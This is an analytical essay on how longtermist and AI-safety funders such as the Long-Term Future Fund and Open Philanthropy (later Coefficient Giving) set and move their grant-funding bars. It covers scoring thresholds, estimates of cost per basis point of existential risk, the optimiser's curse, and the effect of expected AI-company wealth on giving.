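The missing verdicts matter less than they seem to. In November the managers had told another reader that grants just above the bar looked similar in quality to those just below it. If that was still true, a donor could expect roughly the same value from the next grant the fund would make as from the last one it made.

The 19 marginal applications in the two later lists are fairly similar. Sixteen concern AI, and most would pay one person to do research or change careers over a few months to about a year. The median request was $35,000 in the November list and $50,000 in the last list. Many of the applicants had published papers, worked professionally for several years or held an earlier grant, so they look stronger than the students in Zhang's description. This is consistent with a bar above its 2022 level, but the later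 posts also describe applicants in much more detail, which would make them look stronger even if the bar had not risen. The last list describes achievements at length and hardly mentions weaknesses, so a donor can't see what made any of those applications borderline.

### How well the scores measured value

Zhang and Parikh acknowledged the main weakness of their schedule, which is that managers generally scored an application by how likely it was to reach the threshold, without trying to estimate its value per dollar. A project that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily twice as good as one that scores 2, and a donor can't calculate how much value the fund lost by raising the threshold from 2.5 to 2.9.

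The managers also took less care scoring applications that were clearly above or below the threshold. This saves time, since a manager who is sure an application should be funded doesn't need to decide between 3.8 and 4.4. But it makes the scores less reliable for ranking all the applications, which is how Parikh used them. The order at the top of the list determined which grants went into the $100,000 group, and the managers had little reason to get that order right.

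Changing the threshold causes the same difficulty. Parikh's list covered the six months before August 2023. The threshold was mostly 2.5 during that period, so the managers had been most careful with scores near 2.5. An application at 3.2 had looked fairly safe in May and might have received only a rough score. In August, it was close enough to the new threshold that a small error in its score could matter.

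Errors close to the funding threshold are the most common but usually do little harm, because choosing the wrong one of two almost equally good applications wastes very little money. Giving an outstanding project a score of 1 after a quick look is a much worse mistake. The fund's procedure offered limited protection against this, since other managers generally gave less attention to applications that looked like obvious rejections.

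The bar could also vary by field, depending on who scored the applications. In the September session, one manager said the fund had supported too many biosecurity projects, and another reported voting lower on them than colleagues did. Some managers and advisers would have refused every biosecurity grant if the fund had only $100,000. A manager also mentioned that nobody had objected to a recent decision to reserve nearly all of the fund's limited money for AI alignment research. While that decision stood, a good biosecurity application could go unfunded regardless of its average score.

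Another problem affects the choice of example grants, but not the fund's decisions. Zhang and Parikh gave each grant in a group the same chance of selection, regardless of its size. A commenter objected that donors care about where their dollars go, so a grant's chance of selection should be proportional to its size. Suppose a group contains ten grants of $5,000 and one of $150,000. The large grant accounts for 75% of the money but has only a 9% chance of being picked in a single random draw. The fund's grant sizes varied even more, with 5% at or below about $2,000 and another 5% at or above about $169,000. One of the post's authors agreed with the objection.

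Zhang and Parikh gave five examples for the $5 million group, one of them priced by the hour. The other four total $107,500, less than 3% of the $4 million that this group adds to the one above. The examples help show what the managers considered borderline, but a reader can learn little from them about how the fund would have divided the $4 million.

### Saving for months but not for years

If an unusually large donation arrived in August, the managers might spread it over the autumn so that September's applicants didn't face a much lower bar than November's. They generally didn't save money from one year for the next. After a very good year for donations, they would look harder for applicants and lower the bar, and after a bad one they would raise it or send applicants to other funders. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, planned to spread a known fortune over decades.

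Zhang and Parikh gave three reasons for this policy. The managers had no special knowledge of how much longtermist funding there would be in future years, and thought that donors should decide when the fund was a good use of their money. Donors could also invest savings more aggressively than the fund, which kept most of its cash in a bank account. And donors had complained about funds that were slow to spend what they received.

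Letting the bar swing like this reduces the good that the fund's money does. One manager suggested in September 2023 that the value of research spending rises roughly with the logarithm of the total. If that holds for the fund's kind of project, an extra dollar does four times as much good in a year when such projects receive $2 million as in a year when they receive $8 million, so saving some of the $8 million would help. The manager similarly concluded that the field as a whole should spread its spending over the years, but said that this wouldn't much affect a fund that doesn't save.

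Under the fund's policy, that job fell to its donors, who could hold money back in rich years and give more in poor ones. To do it well, they needed to know where the bar was, which they could learn from the lists of marginal grants. In August 2023, when Open Philanthropy was temporarily adding $2 to every $1 donated, Zhang and Parikh encouraged people to give if they thought the grants beyond the $1 million level were valuable. Donations recovered, and by spring 2024 the bar was back to about its level in early 2023, when the threshold was 2.5.

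### Closing the fund without lowering the bar

The fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back and closing it. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It gave out about half of that money, $17.5 million, from January 2022 through March 2024.

Parikh gave his own reasons in *Closing the LTFF*. He and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable, and he doubted how well full-time grantmaking develops good judgement. He had also grown tired of fitting his choices around the legal and reputational limits of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Some of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals, for-profit companies or projects close to policy advocacy, and these took disproportionate time. He had become less willing to consider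 such proposals at all, which was an obstacle for them in addition to the threshold.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept roughly $2.8 million to distribute to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to the new Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. One advantage of this plan, according to Parikh, was that the managers wouldn't have to lower their bar significantly to use up the money. They might have had to if they had tried to spend it all quickly on the fund's usual applicants.

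The plan created a possible conflict of interest because Oliver Habryka was both a manager of the fund and the founder of Lightcone Commons. Lightcone waived its 5% in fees on the money. A commenter welcomed this but thought the larger risk was bias in choosing recipients, since evaluators in such a small field would know many applicants.

Parikh didn't want a new team to inherit the old fund's name. He thought its record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and that the new managers should earn their own reputation. The same reasoning applies to the bar, because what a score of 2.5 means depends on who gives it. Some of the old managers still work part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which uses the same procedure. Its *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale from −5 to +5, with a threshold "likely set to between 2.5 and 3".

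The Transformative AI Fund has a narrower remit than its predecessor, though the old fund already focused mostly on AI. It mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, along with work that helps those fields, such as training and forecasting. A small minority of grants may go to other questions about advanced AI, including whether digital minds could be sentient. For now, it will support biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they involve AI. The fund expects grants above $300,000 to be rare and doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million for the foreseeable future.

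Lowe Lundin, who runs the new fund full-time, did not announce a scoring threshold at its launch. He promised quarterly reports with examples of what the fund supports and why, starting before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge the fund by them.

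## Estimating the value of a dollar directly

Open Philanthropy's tiers and the Long-Term Future Fund's scores rank grants without measuring how much good a dollar does. In the post that announced the tiers, Karnofsky described a value-based bar that would measure this, and called it the ideal method "in theory". Staff would estimate the value per dollar of each proposal and of the grants they expect to consider in future, for example by how much each reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or another disaster that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential). They would then fund every proposal that has a higher value per dollar than the weakest grant they would otherwise ever make.

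The last dollar is the money for that weakest grant. "Last" refers to order of value, so a funder may well spend it early. For example, a funder might have $3 million to spend on grants that cost $1 million each. This year it has two proposals, worth 8 and 4 points per $1,000, and its staff expect three next year, worth 9, 6 and 5. The best three of the five are worth 9, 8 and 6, so the last dollar yields 6 points per $1,000. The funder should make one grant now and save $2 million, although it could afford both. If the staff instead expected next year's proposals to be worth 3, 2 and 1, the best three would be worth 8, 4 and 3. The bar would fall by half, from 6 to 3, and the funder should make both of this year's grants now.

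Savings also earn a return. At the 5% a year that Karnofsky assumed, $1,000 grows to about $1,630 in ten years. If that money then goes to a grant that yields 6 points per $1,000, it produces about 9.8 points, so a grant made today would have to yield 9.8 points per $1,000 to match it.

Karnofsky had tried to make such estimates and seen others try, but none had led to recommendations he trusted more than his informal ranking. He hadn't ruled out the approach, but he thought that doing it well enough to change decisions would take much more work, and he wanted staff to spend the time finding and evaluating grants.

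### A floor for the last dollar

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described one of these attempts in a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She started with GiveDirectly, a charity that makes the kind of cash transfers Open Philanthropy had used as a benchmark in global health. So many people are about equally poor that GiveDirectly could have taken all of Open Philanthropy's money and each dollar would still have done almost as much good. The last dollar Open Philanthropy spent on global health should therefore do at least about as much good as a dollar given to GiveDirectly.

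Cotra wanted a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a single project that could spend billions of dollars at a reasonable and fairly constant return. She looked for one in biosecurity, because laboratories and vaccine stockpiles are expensive. AI safety was a small field at the time, and it wasn't clear who could have used that much money.

The project she considered would speed up the response to new pathogens. It might pay for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, tools to identify a new virus on site, and stockpiles. Cotra assumed that humanity would eventually develop a fast response anyway, so the money would only bring it forward by several months or a year. The benefit is the part of the existential risk from pandemics that the faster response removes during that time:

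cost per world saved = *C* / (*T* × *r* × *f*)

Here *C* is the cost, *T* is the number of years gained, *r* is the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic, and *f* is the fraction of that risk that a fast response removes. Cotra gave the structure of the calculation and its result, about $200 trillion per world saved, but not her exact inputs. Some invented inputs that give the same result are a cost of $10 billion, one year gained, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and a fast response that halves that risk. The project then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving the world, and $10 billion divided by 1/20,000 is $200 trillion.

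Cotra called this "quite good", since the world then produced more than that in two years. She meant it as a conservative figure and thought AI safety offered better value. The estimate reassured Open Philanthropy staff that the longtermist teams could sensibly use a much larger budget. It didn't change how fast the organization was spending, because those teams were struggling to find enough suitable grantees.

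A floor can rule a grant out, but a proposal that easily beats the pandemic project could still fall below the bar if AI safety work is far better value than that project. Cotra had begun a second estimate, focused on AI and based on ten interventions that would each receive a tenth of the money. Karnofsky's remarks two years later suggest that this work had not yet given him a number he would use.

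The rule also requires forecasting how many good grants each future year will offer. For AI, Cotra expected the most good grants to be available roughly five to ten years before transformative AI arrives. Earlier than that, funders know less about what will help, and later there may be so much money from other sources that theirs adds little.

### The price of a basis point

Dividing $200 trillion by 10,000 gives $20 billion for a cut in existential risk of 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off…* (November 2021), Linchuan Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum what they would pay for that cut. The price works as a funding bar, and a higher price means a lower bar because the funder accepts less risk reduction per dollar.

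Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point if the estimate was "resilient", meaning unlikely to change much with further study. At $300 million, he leaned towards funding urgent projects but wanted more research on the others. At $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding a project immediately, though he would pay for research and early development in case more money arrived later. Far above $10 billion, he opposed funding it.

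Zhang had worked backwards from an intervention he declined to name. People had gone from rejecting it to supporting it without much new evidence. If they now thought it was just worth funding, its cost and its effect on risk implied a price for each basis point of risk removed. He then raised that price because he suspected he was more optimistic about the intervention than grantmakers were. If they expected it to remove less risk, they were accepting a higher price per basis point. He also considered how much money might reach the field in future.

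Oliver Habryka's "very rough gut estimate" was $1 billion. He thought the field was already funding better projects than that but doubted they could expand greatly without losing value. Another respondent used Benjamin Todd's claim that Long-Term Future Fund grants were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as grants from a global health fund. If the global health fund saved a life for $4,250 and a basis point of extinction risk equaled 800,000 lives, the price per basis point was $34 million to $340 million. The respondent called this a "wrong method" because it assumed the cost-effectiveness it was supposed to find.

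Others started from the value of the world. One took a basis point of about 7 billion people, or 700,000 lives, and multiplied it by $5,000 per life to get $3.5 billion. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, included future generations by valuing each year of a person's life and discounting later years. With 7 billion people, $5,000 per person per year and a 5% discount rate, he valued a basis point at $70 billion. With 10 billion people, $10,000 per person per year and a 0.01% discount rate, the same formula gave $100 trillion.

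*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Nuño Sempere, 2026) argues that funders choosing between existential risk projects need to answer a different question from the one addressed by estimates like these. Sempere gives the example of headphones that he valued at $6,000 or more for their effect on his health and work. He shouldn't pay that much for them, because shops sell excellent ones for under $500. Similarly, a basis point of risk reduction may be worth trillions of dollars, but a funder shouldn't pay $1 billion for it if the same money could buy ten basis points elsewhere.

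SoGive, which advises donors, commissioned the piece a few years before Sempere posted it in July 2026. He looked for a lower and an upper limit. For the lower one, he divided all the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk, which gave about $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13 million. For example, at $5 million per basis point, $10 billion would be just enough to remove a total risk of 20%, or 2,000 basis points. Sempere thought funders should eagerly accept any project this cheap. If the available money doubled and the risk stayed the same, the limit would double too, so the figure may be out of date now that the field has more money.

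The upper limit came from an imagined worldwide effort that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. This effort would cost about $3 billion per basis point, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. Sempere took a higher cost per basis point as a sign of gross inefficiency, because a project at that cost could not solve the problem even if the whole world copied it.

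He also estimated how much past AI safety research had cost per basis point of existential risk reduced. He assumed that between 300 and 10,000 people had worked in the field for an average of 3 to 7 years, at $70,000 to $150,000 per person a year, and had reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. The result was $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives about 1,700 people, 4.6 years, $102,000 a year and 14 basis points, or roughly $57 million per basis point. This is an average over past work, so the next researcher may achieve less. Sempere also left out any harm the field had done, such as by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become.

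| Estimate | Price per basis point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2021 | $20 billion | Faster response to new pathogens, meant as a floor |
| Zhang, 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | One unnamed intervention, adjusted |
| Habryka, 2021 | About $1 billion | Intuition |
| Respondent using Todd's claim, 2021 | $34 million to $340 million | Assumed cost-effectiveness of the Long-Term Future Fund |
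| Respondent counting present lives, 2021 | $3.5 billion | $5,000 per life |
| Sempere, 2021 | $70 billion and up | Value of present and future lives |
| Sempere, posted 2026 | $5.4 million and $3 billion | Lower and upper limits |
| Sempere, posted 2026 | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Past AI safety research |

Several of the prices fall between $100 million and $1 billion, and Zhang took some comfort that others had reached similar figures independently. The agreement is weak evidence, because most of these people knew the same grants and discussed them with each other. In September 2022, Zhang added a note that his numbers were "very not robust" and that he worried about others building on them. Sempere's review mentions a private document in which Thomas Kwa prices a wide range of projects by working back from Zhang's answer.

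Zhang was confused by Cotra's $20 billion, which was 20 to 200 times his own prices, until commenters pointed out that it was a floor on cost-effectiveness. He also calculated that it comes to about $25,000 per life saved if only people alive today count, roughly five times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. At that price, the spending beats global health only for someone who gives substantial weight to future generations.

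### What a $50,000 grant would have to achieve

At $100 million per basis point, each dollar has to cut existential risk by 1 in a trillion. A $50,000 grant, which might support a researcher for six months, has to cut it by 1 in 20 million.

An investigator might estimate a 1% chance that the research produces a useful safety method, a 10% chance that a leading AI company then adopts it only because of this grant, and a 1 in 10,000 reduction in existential risk if it does. Multiplying the three gives an expected reduction of 10 in 100 million, twice the reduction needed to justify the grant. The table shows the results for this grant at other prices.

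| Price per basis point | Cut needed per dollar | Cut needed from $50,000 | Verdict on a grant estimated at 10 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 100 billion | 50 in 100 million | Reject |
| $100 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 5 in 100 million | Fund |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.5 in 100 million | Fund easily |

A tenfold change in the price is enough to reverse the decision, and the published prices differ by far more than that. A modest change to the investigator's guesses could also reverse it. If the chance of adoption is 3% instead of 10%, the estimate falls to 3 in 100 million and the grant fails at the middle price.

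Nobody can check which guess is right, because a trial would have to compare worlds that received the grant with worlds that didn't. If the underlying risk were 10%, detecting a cut of 5 in 100 million by the usual statistical standards would take about 560 trillion Earths in each group. If a health programme reduced child deaths from 30 to 25 per 1,000, a simple trial would need about 17,000 children in each group. Because trials like this are feasible, a global health funder can state its bar as a multiple of a cash transfer and have some idea of whether a charity clears it.

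A reader asked Zhang whether he would apply his price to small grants and pay $100,000 for a 1-in-10-million cut in risk. He agreed in principle but said, "I don't know how you can get robust estimates that low." The most concrete exception he could think of was asteroids. If they pose a one-in-a-million risk this century, as the philosopher Toby Ord estimated, a measure that removes a tenth of that risk would be worth $100,000. Asteroid risk is easier to estimate than AI risk because astronomers have evidence of how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

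### Using the numbers without trusting them too much

A funder can still settle some questions with a rough price. Ord puts the total asteroid risk this century at a hundredth of a basis point. A funder that pays $100 million per basis point should therefore spend at most $1 million to eliminate it, and can reject a $50 million proposal without deciding exactly how well it would work. Sempere recommended using his two limits similarly, as sanity checks. But the upper limit is more than 500 times the lower one, and a funder's difficult decisions are likely to fall between them.

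A common price could also make decisions more consistent across fields, because investigators wouldn't need to know each other's reference grants. They might still disagree about how much risk a grant removes, but senior staff could see which assumption caused the disagreement.

Written assumptions also let outsiders catch mistakes they couldn't find in an investigator's intuition. Sempere's review cites a Rethink Priorities model in which $8 billion to $20 billion buys a 0.6% reduction in existential risk, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so those inputs give $133 million to $333 million per basis point, about 80 times as much. Either the conversion or one of the inputs must be wrong.

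A funder picks the grants with the highest estimates, and these are more likely than the rest to be overestimates. This is called the optimiser's curse, and it occurs even if staff are as likely to underestimate a typical proposal as to overestimate it. If 100 proposals are each worth 5 points per $1,000 and their estimates range from 2 to 8, the ten with the highest estimates will look much better than the others, but the funder will still get 5 points per $1,000 from each.

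A funder can correct for the curse by moving each estimate towards the average, and moving it further when the estimate is less reliable. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the best guess of a proposal's true value is:

μ + (*x* − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here *x* is the estimate, μ is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of true values (how widely they vary), and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose μ is 4 and τ is 2. An unusual research project has an estimate of 14, but σ is 4 because the staff are mostly guessing. The correction keeps only a fifth of the project's lead over the average, which gives a value of 6. A training course with a long record has an estimate of 9 and a σ of 1. The correction keeps four-fifths of its lead, which gives a value of 8. With a bar of 7, both proposals pass on the raw estimates, but only the course passes after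 the correction. If a few enormous successes account for most of the value, as in hits-based giving, bell curves fit badly and the correction has to change.

Comparing grants by judgement doesn't remove the curse. An investigator can overrate a proposal without writing down a number, and many of the proposals that investigators like most won't deserve it. Experienced investigators may correct for this informally by distrusting a case that looks too good. Explicit estimates let staff make the correction openly, but to do so staff need values for τ and σ. In global health they can learn these partly from trials. In AI safety the correction is a guess, which supports Karnofsky's reluctance to let such numbers overrule the ranking.

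Longview Philanthropy nevertheless uses cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety, though its method differs somewhat from GiveWell's, according to a staff member's comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025). *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates the value of a career in the field from assumptions about the size of the risk, how far work can reduce it, whether someone else would have done the job, and how many people are at stake. Under assumptions its author considered very conservative, an extra early-career researcher was worth as much as a few million dollars a year in donations to the kind of charity GiveWell recommends. The author later endorsed the post only as an illustration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies, and advised readers to enter their own numbers in its calculator.

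Sempere thought that estimating nearer results, such as research papers or contact with policymakers, was more practical than estimating existential risk directly. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) takes a similar approach to 18 AI safety proposals that were open for funding on 31 July 2026. For each proposal, it forecasts a measurable intermediate outcome if a donor gives nothing, part of the request or all of it. The forecast for giving nothing allows for other donors stepping in, so the difference between it and each of the other forecasts is an estimate of what the donation changes. Only the forecast for the amount actually given can be checked, because nobody will see what would have happened with the other two amounts.

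## How the bars moved with the money

A funder that compares today's grants with the last dollar it will spend has to guess how much money and how many good proposals will come later. In his 2023 plan, Karnofsky assumed that proposals would grow faster than capital for a few years, which is a reason to keep the bar high. The plan also relied on the hope that other funders would have appeared by the time Open Philanthropy had spent its money. By 2026, Coefficient Giving was preparing for so much new money that the field might not have enough organisations to use it. Expecting that much money is a reason to lower the bar before it arrives.

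Funders raised or lowered their bars over these years in response to changes in their own capital, what other funders gave, the number and quality of proposals, and beliefs about how soon very powerful AI would arrive. Several of these factors usually changed at once, so total spending is a poor guide to where a bar stood.

### The expansion and collapse of 2022

The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, opened in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and had committed about $130 million by the summer. A new funder of this size makes it easier to get a grant anywhere in the field, because it funds some projects that other funders have turned down and some strong ones that they would otherwise have funded.

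Open Philanthropy's own capital was shrinking at the same time. Much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune came from Meta, Facebook's parent company, whose share price fell by about three-quarters between September 2021 and early November 2022. Outsiders could overestimate the loss, because Meta made up less of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna's portfolio than many people assumed, and public estimates of their wealth left out money already in foundations. Karnofsky still gave the fall as one reason for raising the bar.

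FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and its grantees had to look for money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy partly paused new longtermist commitments, but it honoured existing ones, kept its calls for applications open, and still made urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear the new bar.

Three of the four causes pushed the bar up: capital had fallen, a major funder had gone, and the growing longtermist community was producing more proposals. In early 2023, Karnofsky attributed the higher bar mainly to the loss of other funding and the growth of the community. He didn't mention any change in beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive. Expecting it sooner would have been a reason to spend faster and accept a lower bar.

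### A higher bar with the same spending

A funder can raise its bar without spending less, as Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to do. Suppose two funders each spend $100 million a year on equally good sets of projects, and one of them closes. If the other keeps spending $100 million, it can pay for the better half of each set. Its bar rises to what used to be the middle of its list, and half the money it gave its old grantees now goes to projects the closed funder used to support.

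Open Philanthropy's existing grantees also faced tighter funding. When asked about renewals, Karnofsky said he expected to end funding for more projects than usual, but that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan for such a decision.

The Long-Term Future Fund generally didn't save money from one year to the next, so it had less choice about when to spend, and its funding threshold changed with the donations it received.

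### From $168 million to $1 billion

AI grants from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, then grew very quickly. The table combines figures from two of its reports, both covering money committed, which may differ from money paid out that year.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
| Technical AI safety alone | $46m | $157m | No separate figure |
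| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | Over $150m so far |

This $1 billion appears to be for AI work alone, unlike the figure in the earlier table of funders, because Coefficient Giving reports biosecurity separately here. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

In 2025 the main change was in the proposals. Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's annual letter that more capable AI models had made it easier to do useful safety experiments. In early 2025 his colleagues concluded that the field was now short of money and talent rather than promising research directions. They published a detailed request for proposals and made more than 200 technical safety grants that year. If the technical safety figures are included in the larger totals, as they seem to be, they account for $111 million of the $183 million increase.

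The available money was growing too. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was eager to give faster. Other donors supplied more than $200 million of the money Coefficient Giving directed across all its causes in 2025, over twice as much as they had the year before.

Beliefs about urgency changed later, or at least their effect became visible later. In March 2026 Berger admitted that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted its progress much better than he had. Even so, he thought AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because creating new organisations takes a lot of staff time per dollar granted and he preferred that work to quick growth if he had to choose. Within months, his organisation was on course to nearly triple its AI commitments. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expected powerful AI sooner because of AI progress, the AI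 companies' revenue growth and daily experience with the systems, and gave this as one main reason for the increase. The other was the expected arrival of new donors.

Coefficient Giving's staff recommended two large renewals. One was more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory known for its work on AI control, which means using AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The other was $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch AI's support from Coefficient Giving rose from less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years to almost $23 million a year.

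Large multi-year grants like these also make the annual totals harder to interpret. A funder that switches from one-year to two-year grants will double its commitments in the year of the switch, even if its grantees have no more to spend each month. Longer grants could account for part of the growth from 2025 to 2026, though they are unlikely to explain a rise this large.

### Whether the bar fell

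Total spending alone doesn't show whether a funder has lowered its bar. Spending can grow sixfold because the funder accepts weaker proposals, or because six times as much good work becomes available and the bar stays the same.

In a simple model, the marginal grant's value halves whenever spending doubles and the supply of good people and ideas stays fixed. Raising spending from $168 million to $1 billion would cut that value to about a sixth. If supply tripled over the same two years, the marginal grant would be worth about half of what it was in 2024. Supply would have to grow about sixfold to keep the bar where it was.

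The model probably overstates the fall, because it assumes that Open Philanthropy was already funding everything above its bar in 2024. Berger wrote that the technical safety team had started slowly, so some of the later growth may have gone to projects that would have cleared the 2024 bar if someone had found or investigated them.

Coefficient Giving explains that it is finding many opportunities it is excited about. It still expects to refuse many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. But refusing proposals doesn't show that the bar has stayed the same, because a funder whose bar dropped from 6 points per $1,000 to 3 would still refuse a proposal worth 2 points per $1,000.

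Other parts of the same account suggest a lower bar. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider how they could use more money, including for computing and higher salaries. If a team's salaries rise by half and it does the same work, each dollar of salary buys a third less work. Higher pay may attract better researchers, but some of it will go to people who would have done the job anyway. Most of the organisation's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million also date from 2026. With grants this large, diminishing returns matter within a single organisation, and the last $10 million for a laboratory may be much closer to the bar than the first.

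Coefficient Giving's two reasons for urgency are enough to justify a lower bar. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years has less to gain from saving, and so does someone who expects rich new donors. The most likely explanation for the growth is that there were more good opportunities and the bar also came down.

Public data can't show how much Coefficient Giving's bar has moved since 2023, because its grants database lists the projects it funded but not their tiers or the proposals it rejected. In 2023 Karnofsky published a useful figure, the share of old grants that would clear the new bar. The equivalent today would be the share of 2026 grants that would have cleared the 2023 bar. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published this figure, although staff could estimate it by ranking a sample of recent grants against the old reference grants.

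### How expected money changes today's bar

Suppose a funder's bar is 10 points per $1,000 today, and it expects the bar to fall to 6 in two years because new donors will have funded the best proposals. If it saves $1,000 at a 10% annual return, it will have $1,210 in two years, which will buy about 7.3 points (1.21 × 6). Spending the $1,000 now buys 10 points, so the funder should spend more now.

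It shouldn't spend everything now, though. Each extra dollar today goes to a slightly weaker proposal, and each dollar taken out of savings leaves a slightly better one unfunded later. The funder should keep bringing money forward until the two are equal:

today's bar = later bar × (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the annual return and *t* is the number of years. Suppose the field plans to spend $100 million now and $500 million in two years, and that marginal value again halves whenever spending doubles.

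| | Spending now | Bar now | Spending in two years | Bar in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $100m | 10 | $500m | 6 |
| After bringing $28m forward | $128m | 7.8 | $466m | 6.4 |

Later spending falls by more than present spending rises because the $28 million would have grown to $34 million. After the change, a dollar does as much good whether the funder spends it now or saves it, since 6.4 × 1.21 is about 7.8.

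If funders plan this way, their bars should jump only when something surprises them. FTX's collapse was a surprise, so Open Philanthropy's bar rose suddenly, but people in the field were discussing AI company wealth long before anyone could donate it. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio argued that a donor who expects their favourite charities to receive a lot of new money next year should see their own dollars as worth more now, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026).

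Coefficient Giving has used this reasoning openly in global health. In July 2026 it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected future giving to grow. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* quotes Coefficient Giving's description of the increase as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". The new fund's founders thought AI safety deserved a similar surge.

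Expecting advanced AI soon strengthens the argument. If there is a 20% chance that saved money will come too late to matter, the 7.3 points in the example fall to 5.8. Karnofsky's "crunch time" argument for holding money back could still apply, but Coefficient Giving has less reason to save for that period if AI companies' shareholders will be giving on a huge scale by then.

### The money expected from AI companies

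Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* (2026). Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) put that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. Transformer had estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion in February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion.

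The best-known estimate of the whole wave comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* by Nan Ransohoff (2026), who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May, she did what she called "napkin math", adding 26% of OpenAI's $850 billion valuation for the OpenAI Foundation, 80% of the Anthropic founders' likely stake, and a cautious figure for Anthropic's employees. The total was about $370 billion. She assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of it, or $37 billion, a year. If both companies doubled in value and donors aimed for 15%, they would spend around $100 billion a year.

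More detailed figures for Anthropic appeared around its IPO. The company has promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which Ransohoff's estimate didn't include. It also matches employees' share donations, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (2026) reports estimates by the news site TechCrunch for the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match.

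| Source of money | Ransohoff, May 2026 | Estimates from October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220bn | $130bn |
| Anthropic's founders | $90bn | $112bn |
| Anthropic's employees, with company match | $60bn | $76bn |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Not included | $80bn |
| Total | $370bn | About $400bn |

The $130 billion comes from *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). It implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, well below the valuation Ransohoff used five months earlier. If Ransohoff's valuation is right, the second total is closer to $490 billion. The later estimates also use different share prices, so the two totals are similar partly by coincidence.

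Most of this money can't reach a charity yet. Mint reported that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most employees have to schedule sales in advance, many at least 60 days ahead. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* (2026) describes the timetable in the company's prospectus, under which up to 1.6 billion shares, less than a tenth of the company, could become available for sale in the first 76 days. The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so it should happen by mid-May 2027 at the latest.

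Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, each sold shares worth more than $280 million the day after trading began, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). They may give most of the proceeds away, but they have no deadline. The founders' pledges are voluntary and they can withdraw them, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* (2026). Some employees' shares will go into donor-advised funds, where a donor sets money aside for charity and recommends grants later. Ransohoff gives a typical payout of 20% to 25% a year for these funds, which is fast by the standards of foundations but leaves most of the money unspent after the first year.

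### How much would reach AI safety

Ransohoff's critics doubt her 10% assumption the most. By her figures, foundations typically pay out 5% to 9% a year, so she considered 10% fairly conservative once donor-advised funds were included. A participant in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that rich people gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year during the two earlier waves of American wealth. The participant thought the estimate could be far too high, but also that it could be far too low. Berger thought it was probably about right.

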